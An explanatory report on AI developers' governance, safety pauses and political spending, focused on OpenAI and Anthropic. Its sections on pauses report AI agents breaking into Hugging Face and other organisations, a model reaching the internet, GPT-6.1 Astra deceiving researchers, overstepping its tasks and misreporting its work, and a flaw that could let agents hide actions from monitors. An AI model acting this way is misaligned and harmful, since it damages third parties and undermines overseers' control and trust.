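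All of this evidence comes from economies that still need people for most of their work, so we can infer very little from it about full automation. A shortage of entry-level jobs could be the start of a much wider decline, or a temporary adjustment while employers work out what beginners should do. Good wages wouldn't rule out a later decline. In a simple illustrative model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

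Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, their governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could work.

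## Can a company's legal structure protect safety from its investors?

If governments came to depend on a few AI companies, it would matter even more who controlled those companies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which shareholders elect and can remove the directors, who choose the chief executive. A chief executive who gives up profit to make AI safer may therefore lose the job. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent this by giving some of the shareholders' usual power to other people. This can protect leaders who want to be careful, but it does less to restrain those who don't.

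### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large American companies register in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act carefully and loyally, and must ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interests. Courts rarely overturn an honest, informed business decision, so directors could delay releasing a risky model if they thought an accident would hurt the company later. The delay would be harder to defend in court if they admitted that it would cost shareholders $20 billion and protect only people with no stake in the company.

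Directors have the least freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

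A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and its stated public benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its directors could refuse an offer like Musk's because they distrusted the buyer.

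They could also accept it. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. It protects any balancing decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. In the invented example of an early release, waiting would cost the company $20 billion and spare society an expected loss of $250 billion. The law would allow a board to wait, but it would probably also allow a board to release the model after studying the danger and deciding that patients needed it.

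Very few people can challenge the decision in court. Directors owe no legal duty to the people who are meant to benefit, so those people can't sue them for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million, or 2% of the company if that is less. Most shareholders won't object to directors favoring profit, though a campaigner could buy $2 million of shares to sue.

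Shareholders can also replace directors whose priorities they dislike, so a public purpose gives little protection if ordinary investors still choose the board. The French food company Danone wrote social and environmental goals into its articles in 2020, with 99% of votes in favour. Nine months later, after activist investors had complained about Danone's financial results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change.

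### What OpenAI gave its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but they had no right to profits and could not vote out the board. This structure protected OpenAI well from investors, but the non-profit could not raise as much money as it thought large models would need.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a business that let investors earn a limited profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above the limit would go to OpenAI's non-profit, whose directors controlled the business and had no duty to increase profits.

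In November 2023 those directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

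The people who forced this reversal couldn't vote the directors out, but they could leave the board in charge of a company with no staff. Many employees held valuable equity that the crisis put at risk. Money may not have been their main reason for opposing the board, since it had barely explained its decision and many of them admired Altman. The directors never said they were acting to stop a dangerous release, so we can't tell whether staff would have resisted that kind of decision as strongly.

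In December 2024, OpenAI proposed freeing its business from the non-profit's control. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. In October 2025, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

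The attorneys general set several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law because it requires directors to set shareholders' returns aside, not just weigh them. Public officials can also enforce the agreement without owning any shares. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. OpenAI had a year to find at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also on the company's board. One critic told Fortune (2026) he would not be surprised if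 OpenAI asked to change the agreement to get a better price when it lists its shares.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave the non-profit tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business. A federal judge declined to block the change before a trial, and OpenAI completed it while the case was pending. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he had a commercial reason to sue as well as a public-spirited one.

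### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's seven founders all used to work at OpenAI. They have divided control of their own company between themselves and a trust.

Anthropic's founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters regardless of how much of the company they own. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together have at most 49.9% of the total. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide. The founders keep their majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

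The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. They receive no money from the share and can't sell it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

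The Trust has partial control of the fourth seat. La Nación reports that the Trust chooses three directors alone and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control this committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder can elect most of the board.

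The Trust can therefore be sure of three directors, and so can the founders, who have a majority of the votes for the remaining seats. A vacancy could decide which side wins a vote. According to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October, before the listing, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the remaining six directors had split evenly, he could have decided the vote.

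Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust entirely if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares, Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

If Anthropic ignored the Trust's rights, either the trustees or the founders' company could sue. Outside shareholders would find it much harder. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), they would need at least 10% of the voting power, not counting the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. They would have to hold that stake for a year before suing and keep it until the case ended. At early December's price, 10% of Anthropic was worth about $160 billion. A campaigner with $2 million could sue over the balance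 between profit and public benefit, but could not afford the stake needed to enforce the Trust's rights.

### Who could stop a profitable release?

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in an extra $5 billion next quarter. A safety researcher discovers that the model occasionally breaks into other companies' computers. No customer has complained, and fixing this would take three months.

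The researcher can't stop the release alone. Sharma writes that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are good enough. They can delay the release, and public investors can't vote them out for it.

The researcher needs allies on the board to delay a release. Suppose the Trust's three directors vote to wait and the founders' three vote to release. If the seventh director votes to wait, the board can order a delay and dismiss the chief executive if he refuses. If the seventh votes to release, the release goes ahead, because the Trust can't replace that director without the nominating committee's consent.

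| Who | What they could do to stop the release | Who could remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Warn managers and directors | Managers |
| Chief executive | Refuse to approve it | A majority of the board |
| Board | Order a delay or dismiss the chief executive | The Trust for three seats, the founders for three, and both together for the seventh |
| Trust | Elect directors who favour a delay | The founders with enough employees |
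| Public shareholders | Complain, sell their shares or sue | Nobody, but they can't outvote the founders |

The Trust can block some releases directly. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks to justify going ahead, both the board and the Trust have to approve its risk report. Anthropic doesn't need both approvals if it relies on a different argument, such as the claim that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic wrote the policy that sets these rules and has already rewritten it.

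Even a determined Trust might act too late. Gadinis points out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and would have to remove directors instead. That could take weeks, while Anthropic could release a model in an afternoon.

### Does founder control make a company more careful?

The votes held by Anthropic's founders give them a good deal of protection. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the structure could make it harder to carry out a hostile takeover or vote out directors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the founders may make decisions that hurt its business, even in the long term.

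Shielding founders from investors makes AI safer only if the founders are more careful than the investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes, so those shareholders could not outvote him. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

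Anthropic divides the founders' power among seven people, so one reckless founder could not use the Class F share alone. But they have worked together for years and two of them are siblings, so they may make the same mistakes.

| Company | Public benefit corporation? | Who has most control? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Yes | The founders and the Trust |
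| Google (Alphabet) | No | Its two founders, through shares with extra votes |
| Meta | No | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Musk |

Neither Google nor Meta has an outside body like the Trust or the Foundation to choose directors. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it had given up that status by May 2024, a few months after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. A company's controlling owner can drop a public purpose fairly easily if nobody else has the power to stop it.

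The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including some options, worth roughly $30 billion in early December. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, he would lose about $1.5 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so most of that loss would fall on the causes they support. But a founder who wanted to fund medical research might still regret losing the money.

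### What a stock market listing reveals

Going public has already made Anthropic more open about the Trust. A forum critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust and that outsiders couldn't see the terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the terms were still secret on 22 October 2026. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement, which critics had sought for years, along with its prospectus.

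Gadinis expects Anthropic to reveal more as a public company because investors will keep asking questions. He thinks this pressure could be as powerful as anything in its corporate structure. That is plausible for failures that might affect the share price. But US law mainly requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. If a model nearly helped someone make a virus but did no damage, the company might decide that investors didn't need to know.

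A share sale can also temporarily limit what a company says. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its governance, the company declined to comment, citing "quiet period" rules that restrict what it can say during a listing.

### Pressure without votes

According to Futurism, the journalist Kevin Roose argues that slowing down releases becomes much harder once index funds and retired people own the shares. If these shareholders sold and the price fell, Anthropic would find it harder to raise money and keep its staff. An engineer whose shares had just lost a third of their value might accept an offer from a competitor.

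After Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought it could.

Hadfield seems right about the risk. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, if the board dismissed Dario Amodei. They also have a formal role, because the founders need their support to overrule the Trust. In a dispute over a profitable release, the Trust's survival could depend on people whose savings would grow if the release went ahead. Some employees joined because they worry about AI, so they might well side with the Trust anyway.

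The listing also gives the co-founders a reason to be patient. According to The Tech Portal, they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. This gives them less reason to rush out a model that would raise the share price now but might cause a scandal a few months later. The effect lasts only until the waiting period ends.

### Amodei's promise on the day of the listing

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message that Hindustan Times reproduces. He added that the listing had strengthened the company's finances.

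Sharma suggests that boards should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic's committed computing payments over 90 days come to about $17 billion, or 7% of its cash after the listing.

But the promise isn't binding. It doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or who could object if Amodei decided too soon. Courts usually treat such broad assurances as too vague for shareholders to sue over. Anthropic replaced even its more precise 2023 promise to pause. Three weeks before the listing, the Los Angeles Times had similarly criticized Anthropic's official purpose, comparing it with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google went public, the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their privacy.

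The promise may still have some effect, because employees and journalists can quote it if Anthropic rushes a release. Sharma proposes firmer rules, under which a company would state in advance who can order a pause, what evidence would trigger it and who can override it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release, and managers who bypassed the process would face penalties. Anthropic could adopt these rules without a new law, and the Trust could replace any of its three directors who ignored them.

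## What have developers given up for safety when it cost them money?

Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure is easier to judge alongside what developers have already given up for safety. A safety decision reveals most about a company's priorities when the company sacrifices revenue, time or a lead over competitors without being forced to by the law or an emergency. A restaurant that closes on a busy Saturday because the chef thinks she smells gas has put safety ahead of the evening's takings, whereas one that closes during a kitchen fire has no choice.

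Whether a company chose to pause is a test of its motives. A forced pause can still prevent an accident, but a company that stops only when forced can't be relied on to stop before the first accident.

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Some larger training runs stayed paused for longer, and the biggest restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path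 to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only part it has quantified is monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run its models. If a set of experiments used $100 million of computing, monitoring would cost about another $20 million. This expense continues after the pause, and a competitor that monitored nothing could spend the money on research instead.

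The two-week pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities because it was a response to an emergency. The agents had already attacked another company, and a second attack could have led to more damage and lawsuits. The longer wait for the largest run is better evidence, because OpenAI had already resumed some training by then and could have restarted that run too.

OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a site that provides services for programmers, a couple of months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only on 11 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026). Outsiders know of no pause after the earlier attack, which may mean that OpenAI pauses when the public finds out. But OpenAI may not have known about the RubyGems attack at the time, as it has been searching its models' past activity since July. It has told more than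 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI had more choice about slowing Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

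OpenAI's delay of Astra was short. It released the model in early September, about four weeks after its announcement, though nobody outside the company knows the original planned release date. At first, OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which probably cost it some sales to security firms.

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard hacking exercise would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The delay can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI says it came from several long-running projects.

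OpenAI followed its own rule when doing so was inconvenient, six months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. But OpenAI's rule is no more permanent than Anthropic's promise was. OpenAI is already rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### The September pause and a shelved model

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, then resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

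While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Restarting without this exercise would have been dangerous. OpenAI then resumed training with internet access blocked. The Straits Times reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not checked this claim.

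An emergency, though a smaller one, prompted this pause too. OpenAI had contained the incident, and a less careful company might have fixed the configuration error and carried on the same afternoon. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked other companies that year, and another attack would have been very embarrassing.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because it came before the model reached customers. The company had planned to launch the model in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or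 at telling users what work it had done.

No law prevented the launch, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason, because customers would have noticed some of these faults. A company that asks an agent to tidy its accounts doesn't want it to open other programs and then lie about what it did.

The decision also seems to have cost OpenAI little. It had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news came out, so customers had something new to buy. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers got an improved Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned.

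GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the shelved GPT-6.1, was more dangerous in at least one respect. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. It also advertised that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one test at a twentieth of the cost. The launch came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so OpenAI was still competing after shelving GPT-6.1.

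### OpenAI's postponed listing

On 12 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". A listing could have raised tens of billions of dollars, so postponing it looks like a large sacrifice.

But the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing, partly because of the stock market, according to Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026). Shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX had risen after its listing and then plunged. The Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, called Altman's remark a "cheeky dig" at Anthropic, which was about to list.

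OpenAI could also raise money without listing its shares, and by November it was seeking private investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Postponing the listing didn't delay any model, though it may have spared the company some pressure from shareholders while it decided what to do about GPT-6.1. Outsiders will also have to wait longer to see the company's accounts.

In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in the interest of its business and shareholders. The postponed listing is a poor example, because it may well have benefited both.

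### From June's warnings to September's call for a slowdown

Over about two weeks in late May and early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation and called for a global slowdown. In the same two weeks, both released their most powerful models yet, offered programmers free tools and filed confidentially to go public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, found the contrast between the warnings and the companies' actions obvious.

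A company can call for a common limit and keep competing without being hypocritical. Someone may likewise support higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because one person's contribution would achieve little. But the June warnings aren't evidence that either company would accept a loss, since neither announced one.

By September, employees were issuing warnings too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Coxon's resignation was a clearer personal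 sacrifice than anything the companies had announced that week.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models that its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also called for American regulation, an international agreement that included China and, until the law changed, voluntary cooperation between developers. This cooperation would need a legal waiver, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law.

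Altman made the same promise about evaluators. He told Fortune it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody" by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). Musk suggested that developers check the safety of one another's models before release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported slowing down.

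Companies that sell to AI developers were less enthusiastic about the proposed slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with President Trump, who called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax. Hock Tan of Broadcom said the debate had not changed his expectations for chip sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Both companies would lose business if developers trained fewer models. The analyst Gene Munster compared the slowdown to driving at 195 mph instead of 200.

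Some critics thought a slowdown would suit the companies proposing it. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent testing but opposed limits negotiated by the leading developers. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. The Economist judged that none of Amodei's proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's models were already good enough for most business customers, and a general pause would also slow the makers of cheaper open models that were taking some of its business.

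These critics may be right about the benefits to Anthropic, but a policy can be good for both a company and the public. Still, their argument means that supporting a shared slowdown reveals little about a developer's willingness to make sacrifices. Slowing down alone reveals more, because competitors can then catch up.

### What Anthropic delayed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures followed actual harm to outsiders.

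Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model comes closer to passing the test. In late November, Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard. He would extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*. CoinGape says the delay moves the model's release to January 2027, while other reports describe a later start to training. Either way, customers would probably wait longer for the model.

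Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would halve its lead. Anthropic announced the delay publicly just over a week after its listing, when disappointing new shareholders could have been expensive.

Even so, outsiders can't check how long the delay is, because Anthropic had not published the original date. Companies often finish complicated projects late, and citing safety looks better than admitting that a data centre isn't ready. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but an outside evaluator with access to its plans could rule it out. The company also had more than enough cash to wait.

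### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice when it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes without exception, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, the Department of War (the Defense Department) declared the company's products a supply chain risk and barred them from its contracts.

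No law or emergency had forced Anthropic to refuse. The government was pressing it to agree, and the company kept refusing after it knew what the punishment was. Most of the people it wanted to protect from surveillance were not its customers.

Anthropic sued, and in August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the first case applies only if a supplier has bad motives. The appeals court decided that the second law requires only a reasonable concern about risk.

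The government had some evidence for its concern. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. This is also a safety problem, and a commander might reasonably prefer a less principled supplier because of it.

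The appeals court ruled 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

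The lost federal sales now look small next to the rest of Anthropic's business. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, although the article gets the date of the ban wrong and may not be reliable elsewhere. That sum would have been about eight days' sales at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion, and was less than one day's by October 2026.

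The wider damage could be greater. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contract protections, Nolan reports. Defence contractors may have to remove Claude from their government work. A think tank aligned with Trump has also used Anthropic's openness about danger against the company in court. It cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI when urging the court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

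The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would hold back a dangerous model that everyone else wanted to buy, because that would affect nearly all its customers rather than one.

### How much did restraint cost?

Developers made some of these decisions when no one outside the company had been harmed, so they sometimes stop without a public accident.

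| Decision | Length | What prompted it | Main known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in the summer | Two weeks, longer for some large runs | The attack on Hugging Face | Research time and lasting monitoring costs |
| OpenAI slows Astra | About four weeks at most from the announcement to release | Its own tests | A later release with limited access |
| OpenAI pauses again in September | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Research time |
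| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Two to seven weeks until a replacement | Its own tests | A planned flagship release |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Part of any lead over its rivals |
| Anthropic refuses some government uses | Since February 2026 | The government's demands | Federal sales |

Still, all the training and release delays came after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have convinced managers that the danger was real, or it may have made caution better publicity. If publicity was the main reason, the delays should become rarer as people forget the attack.

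Sceptics' best evidence that the delays cost OpenAI little came from its finance chief, Sarah Friar. On 15 September she told CNBC that OpenAI could release advanced models more slowly without hurting its business or growth. She argued that people would still have a huge amount of AI to use if development stopped that day, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But she was also trying to reassure investors, and she said that return on investment would guide OpenAI's next steps even if it had to slow down, according to 财联社's *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* (2026).

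The revenue figures since then mostly support her. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about a quarter in three months, from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. If the pauses hurt either company's sales, the damage was too small to stop rapid growth.

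But sales might have grown even faster without the delays. The reported jump in OpenAI's growth after Astra's launch suggests that an earlier release would have brought in more money. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion of annualised revenue in about 12 weeks means adding about $1.7 billion a week. If a four-week delay set back all of this growth by four weeks, OpenAI would end the year at about $63 billion instead and lose about $1.5 billion of sales over those 12 weeks, roughly a tenth of the total. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because customers could keep buying its older models.

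A $1.5 billion loss would be painful for most companies, but it is only about 0.1% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. Investors would probably forgive it if they expected growth to resume. They might be much less forgiving if a rival used the delay to win customers for good, a risk that grows the longer the delay lasts.

If a developer can spend six weeks on security without losing many customers, it has little excuse for skipping the work, and its competitors have less reason to fear doing the same. Gil Luria, the analyst who thought cloud companies might profit from slower progress, told CNBC that a more serious commitment would require developers to say they would not list their shares, use any more computing or train any more models. Anthropic had instead agreed to $517 billion of computing contracts in the 11 months to August 2026, and it listed its shares in November.

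The best evidence of how much frontier developers would sacrifice for safety comes from delays of less than two months, at companies whose sales were growing quickly. Giving up a profitable model for a year while a competitor sold a similar one would be stronger evidence, but no frontier developer has publicly done that.

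## How does the industry's money affect the rules on AI?

A law could require every developer to hold back dangerous models, so that none of them lost customers to the others. But developers have plenty of money to influence such a law by lobbying officials, funding election campaigns and offering expertise that governments lack. Even without this pressure, a government that counts on AI for growth, rising share prices, tax revenue or military strength has its own reasons not to slow it down.

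### Lobbying and expertise

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) compares these figures, which come from the companies' filings with Congress. They are only roughly comparable because Nvidia uses a different accounting method.

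These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took about 17 minutes to earn what it spent on lobbying that quarter. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same period, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

Lobbying totals don't show what the money achieved. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that companies can list a bill in their filings without disclosing whether they support it. OpenAI, for example, lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could serve safety or the companies' own profits.

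AI companies' expertise may affect the rules more than their lobbying fees do. Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, so officials writing a rule about testing have to ask the companies what a test can find and how long it takes. Suppose a developer tells a committee that two months of testing finds few problems that two weeks would miss. The developer may be right, but the committee has no model of its own to check this on.

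### Election spending on both sides

AI companies and investors paid for two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. Donors to one network, Leading the Future, include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised for the other network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

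The table gives their records in the November 2026 elections, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

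Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of influence because many of its candidates had safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates with a 50% chance each could expect 44 victories even if its spending changed no votes.

The most expensive contest between the two networks was a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The defeat may still have frightened other legislators. It also angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

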